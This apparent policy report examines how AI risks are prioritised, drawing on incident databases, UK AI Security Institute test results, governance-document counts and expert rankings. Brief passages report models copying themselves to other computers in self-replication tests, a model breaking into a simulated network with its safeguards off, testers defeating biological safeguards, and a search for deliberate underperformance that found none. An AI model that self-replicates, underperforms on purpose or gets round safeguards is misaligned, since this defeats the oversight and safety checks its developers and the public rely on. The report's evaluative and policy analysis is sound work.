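The years for cyberattacks run from November to October. American companies must report driverless car crashes, whereas journalists have to find out about a cyberattack and learn that the attackers used AI, so the table doesn't show that driverless cars do more harm than cyberattacks.

### What the databases miss

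A harm enters an incident database only if someone notices it, recognises that AI was involved and leaves a record, and a journalist or contributor picks it up. A woman who finds a fake nude image of herself online can see the harm and will probably guess how someone made it, but a job applicant who gets a rejection email may never learn that a program read the application.

Suppose each of these harms occurs 1,000 times in a year. The figures below are invented.

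| | Sexual deepfakes | Unfair rejections by hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Harm occurs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Someone notices it | 500 | 200 |
| Someone recognises AI's part in it | 250 | 50 |
| The case reaches the database | 100 | 10 |

The database ends up with 10% of the deepfakes and 1% of the hiring rejections. No single step favours deepfakes by more than 2.5 to 1, but the effects multiply, so the agency sees 100 deepfake cases and 10 hiring cases. If it divides 11 investigators in proportion to the cases, ten will work on deepfakes and one on hiring.

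A statistician could correct each count by dividing it by its reporting rate, but hardly anyone knows these rates. If the agency knows only that between 0.5% and 5% of unfair rejections get reported, its 10 cases could represent anywhere from 200 to 2,000. Trends are more reliable than totals as long as the reporting rate stays the same, because a doubling of reports then means a doubling of harm. But the rate often changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 paper on AI insurance, warns that reports in the AIID rise with public interest in AI and fall as journalists gradually stop covering incidents that have become routine.

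Harm that builds up slowly is even less likely to appear. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that the databases it used define an incident as a single event, so there is no incident to report when someone gradually loses the ability to think critically. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, makes a similar point about children who slowly become dependent on a chatbot. None of its cases includes a child's own account, because every report came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform.

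Geography and fame also affect which incidents are recorded. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to American investors, and warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. These papers mostly describe the bias without measuring it, which would require an independent count of the harm. But they agree on its direction, which is to be expected from records based on news.

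An agency wouldn't necessarily avoid this bias by ignoring the databases, and a database at least makes the bias easier to examine. Many of the 42 AI risk professionals whom Mengesha and colleagues interviewed relied on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches.

### What model tests add

Some of those professionals, who worked on safety testing or threat modelling, found incident trends of little use because their priorities depended on what new models could do. If no terrorist has yet used AI to make a pathogen, an incident database will contain no such case, but a tester can still find out whether a model gives useful advice on making one.

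Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the fullest set of model test results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests. AISI's cyber tests often hide "flags", short pieces of text, in a simulated computer network. A model can reach a flag only by completing part of an attack, so a tester can score the result without judging how well the model argued or wrote.

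Testers can also score models on chemistry and biology, though this takes more judgement. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions for each subject and compared models' answers with those of people with PhDs, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. In another test, a model writes instructions for a laboratory procedure. AI graders mark the instructions out of 10, and a score below 5 means an essential component is missing. Scientists then tried some of the instructions in a laboratory to check the marking.

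Model test results are easy to graph. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of cyber tasks suitable for an apprentice, and two years later they completed half. Success rates in simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In biology, people without scientific training had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus if they used a leading model instead of the internet alone.

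AI models then began improving faster at cyberattacks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models soon beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a well-defended simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, because its old tests were becoming too easy. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest attempt cost about $50 and that an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

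AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, so the result shows what the model can do rather than what a member of the public could get it to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Even with these advantages, the result was a big advance from April, when a model first completed a small, weakly defended network.

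### Risks that are hard to score

Each of these tests has a task that a model can finish in hours or days, a way to tell success from failure, and a baseline for the score. The slow loss of human skills has none of these. To find out whether junior doctors who rely on AI get worse at diagnosis, researchers would need to follow them for years alongside similar doctors who don't use it. By the time the results arrived, the doctors would probably be using a different model.

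Testers could study concentration of power, but not by questioning a model. AISI has analysed more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI systems to financial services, to see how much independence they give AI agents. Researchers could use the same kind of data to estimate how many banks or ministries depend on the same three developers. But that would be a study of markets, and AISI writes that it looks for social effects closely tied to models' capabilities rather than more diffuse economic or environmental ones.

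AISI also runs some slower studies of people. In one survey of 2,028 people in Britain, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. So a risk can get onto the institute's agenda even if it can't be tested by having a model find a flag hidden in a computer network, as long as someone turns it into a question that a study of reasonable length can answer.

### When a test result leads to a decision

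Peter Kyle gave rising capabilities as one of his two main reasons for narrowing the British institute's remit in 2025. A test result can also prompt other agencies to act. After AISI published the Zero Energy result on 1 December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Constantin reports that the post told organisations to reassess their defences immediately. The NCSC had reviewed the design of the test network, so its officials already understood the result and had reason to trust it. A team studying hiring software has no similar partner ready to act on its findings.

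The same test is weaker evidence that test results restrain companies. AISI examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and its findings supported OpenAI's view that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability. OpenAI released the model anyway, with safeguards.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

AISI and its predecessor had been testing for cyber risks since 2023, three years before officials reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks. On 3 November 2026, the NCSC warned of a possible surge, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

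Businesses in Japan must report serious leaks of personal data, including suspected ones, to the Personal Information Protection Commission. The table uses the commission's monthly counts of leaks through unauthorised access, from its *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access").

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Over 100,000 people affected | Number affected unknown |
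|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 10 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 3 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 8 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 5 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 15 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 17 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 45 | 197 |

Five times as many reports came in per day in early October as in September. Only 1,256 came in during the entire previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

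Some of the increase could come from better detection or from the way the commission counts. It records the month it receives a first report, so a company that checked its systems in October and found an intrusion from June would add to October's total. A company and its contractor may also both report the same event, so a break-in at a payroll firm with 50 clients could produce 51 reports. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) suggests that multiple reports of the same event may account for an important part of the increase. The growing number of reports in which the number of victims is unknown also suggests that many companies reported before they knew what had happened.

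However, reports of leaks affecting more than 100,000 people also became about five times as frequent, so large leaks did not become a smaller share of the total. Their share should have fallen if companies had merely become more careful about reporting small leaks. Duplicate reports of a few huge leaks could account for some of the increase, but a real rise in successful attacks most likely explains much of it.

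AI's contribution is less certain. *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the Japanese attacks as powered by AI tools, but the commission's table doesn't separate those from the rest. The British evidence is more direct, because the NCSC has identified the software that attackers used. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that these automated tools are "noisy" and so easy to detect. Officials may therefore record a larger share of AI-assisted attacks than of quieter ones by human hackers. If criminals switch to stealthier tools, the recorded number could fall while the attacks continue.

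### How far the attacks confirm the early priorities

The people who put cyberattack on the agenda in 2023 were right that AI would help attackers, but less accurate about how. AISI concentrated on the most capable models and, by 2026, on whether they could get past strong defences. In the attacks the NCSC described, criminals mostly used cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and exploited familiar weaknesses. AI made these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Tests of how cheaply a mediocre model can search thousands of badly protected networks would have been a better guide to this autumn's attacks than tests on one well-protected network. The harder tests may be a better guide to next year's, when criminals may have models as capable as today's best.

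The rise also can't show that cyberattacks deserved priority over other risks, because warnings about measured risks have a better chance of being publicly confirmed. Companies often have to report data breaches, so officials can see in the figures when a warning about cyberattacks comes true. If someone had correctly warned in 2023 that biased hiring software would spread, they would have no graph to show a minister today, because no regulator collects monthly reports of unfair rejections.

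### For and against working on what can be measured

The main argument for measurable work is that other people can check and use it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* argues that testing gives a scientific picture of progress and helps companies fix weaknesses before many people use their systems. It also acknowledges that controlled tests don't assess real-world risk.

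Measurement can reduce alarm as well as increase it. AISI found that using a chatbot to research political issues had almost the same effect on people's knowledge as searching the internet. It also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model that reasoned about deliberately underperforming. Publishing reassuring results makes an institute more believable when it publishes a worrying one. An institute that worked only on power and culture, where results are harder to check, might struggle to earn the same trust from ministers or companies.

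The objection is that oversight bodies end up choosing problems to suit the tools they already have, through the kind of increasing returns that Pierson describes. When a cyber test becomes too easy for models, the obvious next step is to build a harder one, so the cyber team gets more work as models improve. Nobody has to decide that cyberattack still matters more than loss of skills, which has no old test to replace.

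Testing may affect companies' priorities in a similar way. AISI found that safeguards had improved much more against biological misuse than against most other misuse. Its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one system's biological safeguards, but more than seven hours to defeat those of another system released six months later. Companies may have protected people against the gravest danger first, but they also knew that government testers would check those safeguards.

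Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. The defence is a good reason to trust existing test results, but a poor one for leaving a risk off the agenda because nobody has built a test for it. An oversight body could spend part of its budget on working out how to measure such risks.

### What compulsory incident reporting would correct

Driverless cars are an example of good incident reporting. American companies must report a crash if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the damage or injury was serious enough. Such crashes nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. Mengesha and colleagues then estimated how far the cars had driven, which the crash reports don't include, and found that crashes had fallen from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. A regulator who saw only the rise in the number of crashes might have tightened the rules because the technology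 seemed to be getting more dangerous.

For most AI systems, reporting duties are much narrower. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but its definition excludes many harms, and the reports go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a handful of frontier developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither state requires the reports to be published. More reporting of this kind would mostly add evidence about frontier risks.

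A broader duty to report would help with harms that people already recognise. In the invented example, if every case in which someone had recognised AI's part had to be reported to the database, the agency would see 250 deepfakes and 50 unfair rejections, instead of 100 and 10. The ratio would fall from 10:1 to 5:1, but 950 of the 1,000 rejected applicants would still be missing, because people can't report a harm they haven't noticed or don't connect with AI. The wording of the report form also matters. Japanese companies have to report their breaches, but the commission's published figures don't show how many of the attackers used AI.

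For harms that are too private, too gradual or too common for individual reports, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. Hiring software also needs inspection, and an inspector could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent age or sex and compare the results to reveal unfair treatment that no applicant had complained about.

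## Governance documents compared with expert rankings

Governance documents are a separate source of evidence about agendas because a law can mention a risk that appears in no incident database and that no tester can score. Researchers can now tally the risks covered in thousands of pages of these documents. Comparing the tallies with experts' rankings shows which serious risks officials have written little about, though it is much weaker evidence about why.

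### What 684 federal documents cover

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) studied 684 U.S. federal documents, including bills, laws, executive orders and agency guidance. Each document's last major activity, such as its proposal or enactment, was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains.

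A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document on 24 risks and 14 economic sectors. For a risk, a score of 1 meant no mention, 2 meant a few sentences at most, and 3 meant explicit measures against the risk, usually in a paragraph or more. The document had to discuss the risk itself. For example, setting up an oversight committee didn't count as covering "governance failure" unless the document also explained how oversight might fail.

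Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk. Depth is the share of those mentions that scored 3. The table gives 16 of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents that treat it in detail | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 107 | 40% |
| Unreliable systems | 261 | 38% | 71 | 27% |
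| Competitive races | 251 | 37% | 41 | 16% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 | 26% |
| Fraud and scams | 160 | 23% | 62 | 39% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 | 33% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 16% | 48 | 43% |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 13% | 25 | 27% |
| Discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 | 26% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 | 5% |
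| Inequality and job quality | 36 | 5% | 7 | 19% |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 3% | 1 | 5% |
| Interactions among many AI agents | 9 | 1% | 1 | 11% |
| AI welfare | 0 | 0% | 0 | None to measure |

The counts for fraud and for cyberattacks and weapons may be swapped. An appendix to the paper pairs each risk's name with the other's definition, and the experts' study discussed below numbers the two risks in the opposite order. If the model's scores follow that numbering, 160 documents mention cyberattacks and weapons and 112 mention fraud.

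Present harms and frontier risks both get little coverage. Only 13% of the documents mention discrimination, and only 6% mention AI pursuing its own goals. The best-covered subjects, such as security weaknesses and unreliability, don't clearly belong to either group and would be familiar to any buyer of software. "Security weaknesses" refers to ways of attacking an AI system, such as stealing its data, rather than attacks that people carry out with AI.

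Counting the documents that mention a risk also exaggerates some differences. Nearly four times as many documents mention security weaknesses as mention discrimination, but only twice as many discuss them in detail. About 30% of the 2,628 mentions across all 24 risks are detailed. Hung and colleagues suggest that officials may mention a risk briefly to keep rules flexible, or to acknowledge it without intending to do much about it, but the length of a passage isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

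The MIT AI Risk Initiative found a similar pattern in the whole AGORA archive of about 1,000 documents. Security weaknesses, governance failure, unreliability, privacy and lack of transparency had the most coverage. AI welfare, interactions among agents, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm had the least. Most of the archive consists of American federal documents, and the same method produced both sets of scores, so this isn't independent confirmation. The MIT team's suggested explanation, that legislators write most about risks that fit existing legal concepts, is still plausible. A law can require a named agency to secure its systems, but it is much harder to specify who should prevent AI from concentrating power, or how to check that they had complied.

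### How the study measures gaps

Hung and colleagues also wanted to know whether the documents concentrate on the sectors that are most vulnerable. They took vulnerability ratings from a panel of 272 experts, who rated each sector from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable) for each risk. The ratings first have to go on a scale from 0 to 1:

normalised vulnerability = (rating − 1) ÷ 4

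The sector's share of coverage is the proportion of documents on a risk that also mention the sector. The gap is then:

gap = normalised vulnerability − sector share

Finance and fraud are a good example. The experts gave finance a median rating of 5 for fraud, which becomes (5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1. Only 20% of the documents on fraud also mention finance, so the share is 0.20 and the gap is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. (If the fraud and cyberattack labels are swapped, the 20% belongs to cyberattacks and weapons instead.)

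A gap of 0.80 is less alarming than it sounds because the measure tends to produce positive gaps. When experts rate finance's vulnerability to fraud at 5, the gap closes only if every document on fraud mentions finance, including a bill about scam calls that places duties only on telephone companies. A middling rating of 3 becomes 0.5, so half of the documents on a risk would have to mention the sector. Most federal documents are narrower than that, and experts usually gave ratings above 2.5, so nearly every sector appears neglected to some degree. Hung and colleagues therefore use the gaps to compare sectors and warn against reading them as amounts of missing regulation.

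To get one score for a sector, they square its 24 gaps, average the squares and take the square root. This gives large gaps more weight. With only two risks, a sector with gaps of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50, while one with gaps of 0.8 and 0.2 would score 0.58, although the average gap is the same. Squaring also removes minus signs, so a sector's score rises even when the documents mention it *more* than its vulnerability would suggest.

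A second version of the measure includes depth. It replaces the sector share with the square root of the product of that share and an adjusted depth, which is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the proportion of detailed documents. The 0.1 gives brief mentions some credit. If half of the documents on finance and fraud are detailed, the adjusted depth is 0.55, coverage is √(0.20 × 0.55) = 0.33, and the gap is 0.67. If none are detailed, coverage falls to 0.14 and the gap rises to 0.86.

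Finance has the largest gap in breadth of any sector. When depth is included, finance and healthcare have the largest gaps. The experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but only 93 documents (14%) mention it. National security appears in 415 (61%) and public administration in 392 (57%). The experts considered public administration less vulnerable than most other sectors, so its gap in breadth is among the smallest. One likely reason for its heavy coverage is that Congress and the White House can tell federal agencies how to use AI without regulating an industry.

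The results for finance and healthcare are also the easiest to misread, because both sectors already had detailed regulation before modern AI, and AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about it. A bank that lets a criminal empty a customer's account may have broken the same rules whether the criminal cloned the customer's voice with AI or imitated it unaided. Hung and colleagues think that some problems, such as opaque automated decisions, could still fall outside those rules. Checking this would require reading the banking laws, which their study doesn't cover.

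### How 272 experts ranked the same risks

The ratings come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which anonymous experts answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and each needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. They answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds.

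Each expert rated only risks within their own expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, such as the global collapse of democracy.

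They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigations | Breadth in federal documents |
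|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% | 18% |
| Competitive races | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% | 37% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% | 16% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% | 3% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% | 13% |

The first four columns show the five risks the experts rated most severe. The severity scores and the first set of chances assume business as usual. The intervals show the uncertainty in the panel's average, and individual experts differed much more widely. The five severity scores are within 0.05 of one another, so their exact order means little. Two of the risks also overlap. "Cyberattacks and weapons" covers deliberate use of AI to cause harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from those same abilities through misuse, accident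 or an AI's own goals. A model that helps someone make a pathogen could belong in both.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. No risk fell below 5% even with pragmatic mitigations.

### Where the documents and the experts agree

The documents and the experts agree most on competitive races, the danger that companies or countries will release unsafe systems to stay ahead. The experts rank it among the five most severe risks, and it is the fourth most widely mentioned in the documents. But only 16% of those mentions are detailed, and some may not be about the danger. American politicians often argue for beating China at AI, and a language model could easily misclassify that as a warning about racing.

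Dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, and false information rank in the middle of the documents' order, between seventh and eleventh. They stay in that range even if the counts for fraud and cyberattacks should be swapped. Officials wrote about these risks, but far less often than about software security.

Concentration of power is the clearest mismatch. It is fourth on the experts' list but 21st of 24 in the documents, and only one document treats it in detail. It also ranked second when all 272 experts could choose up to three risks that concerned them most, with 23.5% choosing it and 26.8% choosing cyberattacks and weapons. By contrast, overreliance on AI was eighth by concern but 20th by severity, so any gap between the experts and the documents on that risk would depend heavily on which question the researchers used.

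Experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks, even under pragmatic mitigations: dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. Each of the last three appears in at most 6% of the federal documents. The evidence on environmental harm is weaker because so few experts rated it. Still, the two studies together suggest that the largest omissions are economic and political risks, which the usual debate over whether to prioritize present harms or frontier risks tends to leave out.

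No document mentions AI welfare and the experts gave it low ratings, but this doesn't show that the two agree it is unimportant. The severity scale had no category for harm to an AI system, and several experts said they didn't know how to answer. Saeri and colleagues warn against treating those ratings as a judgement that the subject doesn't matter.

### What the document counts can miss

A proposed bill counts as much as an enacted law, though it may never get a vote, while an executive order can redirect several agencies in a day. Some entries are also extremely narrow. One is a section of a flood-monitoring bill on hydrology research fellowships that includes AI as a possible research subject. The counts therefore measure what officials have written about and are a poor guide to what anyone is required to do.

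The documents span six years and three presidential terms, so the totals don't show changes in policy. A 2022 document on fair algorithms still counts in 2026, even if the government has since abandoned the policy. The totals also exclude classified documents, which probably matters most for weapons.

Excluding general laws affects some risks more than others. Federal law has banned discrimination in hiring for decades, so legislators might reasonably see less need for a new AI law on hiring discrimination than for one on model security. Competition law may similarly explain part of the lack of coverage of concentration of power, but not all of it, because that risk includes a small group using AI to gain political control, which competition authorities don't normally police.

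The language model also makes mistakes. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the pilot compared five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* describes a systematic validation as still under way. The MIT team found that the model tends to mark a risk as covered when the document merely contains governance language. An older version, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, says the model misapplied "governance failure" so badly that its high count is unreliable. The instruction about oversight committees in the later study looks like an attempt to fix this.

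Errors of this kind most distort the counts for rare risks. Suppose the model wrongly finds a risk in 2% of the documents that don't mention it. About 13 of the 21 mentions of concentration of power it found would then be false, compared with about 7 of the 332 mentions of security weaknesses. The true coverage of concentration of power could therefore be below 3%, unless the model also missed real mentions.

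### What the expert rankings can miss

People who agree to spend three rounds rating AI risks are probably more worried about them than the average AI researcher. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and 68% were men. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that the panel included staff of the British and Korean safety institutes, so some participants were rating risks that their employers had already chosen to study.

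Having experts rate only their own field has a similar drawback, because they may have chosen the field out of alarm. A bioweapons specialist knows more about bioweapons than a labour market specialist does, but may also exaggerate the risk. If every group exaggerated its own risk equally, the order would still be right, but nobody knows whether they did. Saeri and colleagues also cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy did, so the percentages are less reliable than the broad ranking.

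The severity scale is the hardest problem because it treats very different harms as equal. A million deaths and a loss of $100 billion both count as catastrophic, which implies a value of $100,000 per life. American regulators normally value preventing a death at millions of dollars. A wave of online crime could qualify as a catastrophe without killing anyone, so the 21% chance of catastrophe from cyberattacks and weapons includes outcomes with fewer than a million deaths. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after people testing the survey pointed out that it was too low. This left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", so a loss of $50 billion fits neither category.

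Experts could also give a risk the same score while imagining different harms. One might rate concentration of power highly because they fear a dictatorship, and another because they fear lost wages. A legislature would need quite different laws to prevent these two harms.

Like the Environmental Protection Agency's experts in 1987, the panel didn't rate how easily governments could reduce each risk or what that would cost. If £1 million would greatly reduce AI fraud but barely affect a race between superpowers, an oversight body might sensibly spend it on fraud even if it considered the race more dangerous.

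### Why a gap is not proof of crowding out

The document counts don't show that one risk crowded out another, because a single document can cover several. Each mentions nearly four of the 24 risks on average, and a bill on weapons can also include a clause on discrimination. The percentages of documents that mention each risk therefore don't have to add up to 100%, as shares of staff do.

The documents do not strongly favour frontier risks, which suggests that these risks have not largely displaced present harms. Cyberattacks and weapons are covered in detail by 48 documents, dangerous capabilities by 40, and discrimination by 37. Discrimination might have had 80 without the concern about weapons, but a single total for six years can't show whether it would have. Legislators' time is limited, so displacement could still happen in committee meetings and negotiations that leave no trace in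 the final text.

The case that concentration of power was crowded out is even weaker, since there is no sign that officials ever gave it much attention. Published documents can't show whether its absence was a non-decision or reflected the difficulty of drafting a rule.

### African strategies and the competition from opportunity

Risks also compete for attention with AI's potential benefits. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, argue that African governments are so interested in AI's economic promise that safety gets comparatively little attention. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten countries and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union. They assessed these documents by hand because there were too few for reliable computer analysis.

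All 14 strategies strongly emphasize development. Nigeria, for example, connects AI with its ambition to become a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be Africa's AI hub. The emphasis on safety varies much more.

| Emphasis on safety | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Nigeria, Morocco |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin, Mauritania |

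Where the governments did discuss safety, they mostly wrote about disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found almost no sustained discussion of concentration of power, the erosion of democracy or the dangers of increasingly capable models. Kenya is a partial exception because its strategy discusses the power of technology platforms. In this sample, present harms get most of the limited attention to safety, which is the opposite of what critics of the 2023 summit feared.

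One explanation is that safety is a luxury for governments that still have to provide electricity and basic healthcare. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this but say some of the harms are already occurring. They cite altered audio clips during Kenya's 2022 election and attempts to use generative AI to influence a presidential election in Ghana. They also think technology companies help shape what governments see as a priority.

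Their table is weak evidence that development crowds out safety. Every strategy strongly emphasized development, so that emphasis can't explain why safety scored high in Nigeria's and low in Senegal's. Nigeria's strategy includes a formal method for assessing risks, so a government can evidently write at length about both development and safety. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, but its leaders' speeches scored low. A minister addressing investors has a reason to leave out the risks, and a strategy may promise more than officials can carry out.

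Iluobe and Selvan also argue that once a country has built its infrastructure around foreign systems and adopted foreign standards, it will find both hard to change. Only one African country belongs to the international network of safety institutes, so others are writing many of the rules and tests without African governments. This prediction of lock-in is reasonable and fits the theory of increasing returns, but documents from 2023 to 2026 are too recent to test it.

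### Ranking by urgency and consequence

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes asking two questions instead of using a single severity ranking, which suggests that an oversight body should start with the most severe risk. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and Chinese, British and other experts contributed to the report.

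The first question is how urgent the situation is, which depends on how often harm already occurs, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. The second is how far the harm could reach, how long it could last and whether anyone could reverse it. The answers point to four kinds of response.

| | Consequences are local or easy to correct | Consequences are widespread or hard to reverse |
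|---|---|---|
| More urgent | Contain the harm quickly, warn people and help victims | Test before release, limit or postpone use, and keep a way to shut the system down |
| Less urgent | Manage it routinely and review it periodically | Monitor it for years and adjust early |

A wave of voice-cloning scams would probably go in the top left, a model that can help design pathogens in the top right, and a gradual loss of skills among workers in the bottom right. Cases of the same risk can fall in different boxes, and a case can move from one box to another. A biased chatbot in one small shop might need only routine management, but the same model would need much more if it decided loans across a country.

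The main advantage of this approach is that an oversight body can work on slow risks even when urgent ones rank higher. Monitoring employment requires surveys and economists, while testing a model for weapons knowledge requires scientists and secure computers, so it could begin both without deciding whether unemployment is worse than an epidemic.

The matrix doesn't say how much money each box should get. It also has no numerical thresholds, so two officials could put the same case in different boxes. For example, concentration of power would have widespread consequences that are hard to reverse, but officials who think it is decades away will choose monitoring, while those who think a few companies could become uncontrollable by 2030 will want limits before the next model's release. The Delphi panel's 18% estimate supports treating it as urgent, but only to the extent that the severity scale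 behind it can be trusted.

The World Internet Conference relies more on recorded harm than the Delphi study does. It considers misuse and crime, false information, and failures in critical systems the most pressing areas today because all three already cause substantial damage. It says the evidence on catastrophic risks is mostly capability tests and expert opinion, but still recommends safeguards before deployment because the consequences could be irreversible. It doesn't include concentration of power among its five risk areas, and it leaves out military uses.

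Governments may also lack the means to follow the matrix. Rapid containment depends on hearing about incidents quickly, but the World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

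## Public opinion, news coverage and lobbying

Document counts show what officials wrote about, but not who persuaded them to. Ministers and legislators set the remits of oversight bodies, so anyone who influences what they focus on can indirectly change what those bodies work on. Politicians often say they are responding to the public, as Peter Kyle did when he narrowed the British institute's remit in 2025. Journalists, companies and campaigners also compete for politicians' attention, and most of the evidence about who succeeds comes from the United States.

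### Whether the public leads Congress

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4.9 million public tweets tagged #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles about AI, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff used keyword lists to sort them by frame, meaning whether they presented AI as a source of economic innovation, an ethical problem or a contest with China. Each could have more than one frame.

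Two series that both rise over three years will look related even if neither affects the other. Schiff therefore used an ARIMA model, which accounts for the general trend and for carryover from one week's total to the next, to test whether weeks with unusually many public messages also had unusually many from Congress. The table shows what happened when public messages rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the weekly totals usually vary.

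| Frame | Average messages from Congress per week | Extra messages that week | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 4% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the chance of finding a link at least this strong if none existed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. By that standard, public attention predicted congressional attention to AI in general and to innovation, but not to ethics or competition. News coverage followed a similar pattern. A comparable rise in New York Times articles was associated with 13% more messages from Congress overall and 18% more about innovation.

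The result for ethics doesn't show that Congress ignored the public. There were only about two congressional messages a week on ethics, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The range implied by the p-value runs from a 5% fall to a 31% rise, which includes the 20% rise for innovation.

### Why this is not proof of cause

Schiff treats the results as evidence that influence runs mainly from the public to Congress, because a burst of messages from Congress coincided with only 2.4% more from the public. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a link between two groups within a single week is the same whichever one comes first in the equation. The p-values in the two directions are almost identical (0.003 and 0.002), and the percentages differ largely because Congress's tiny weekly totals vary much more, relative to their average, than the public's 31,000 messages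 do.

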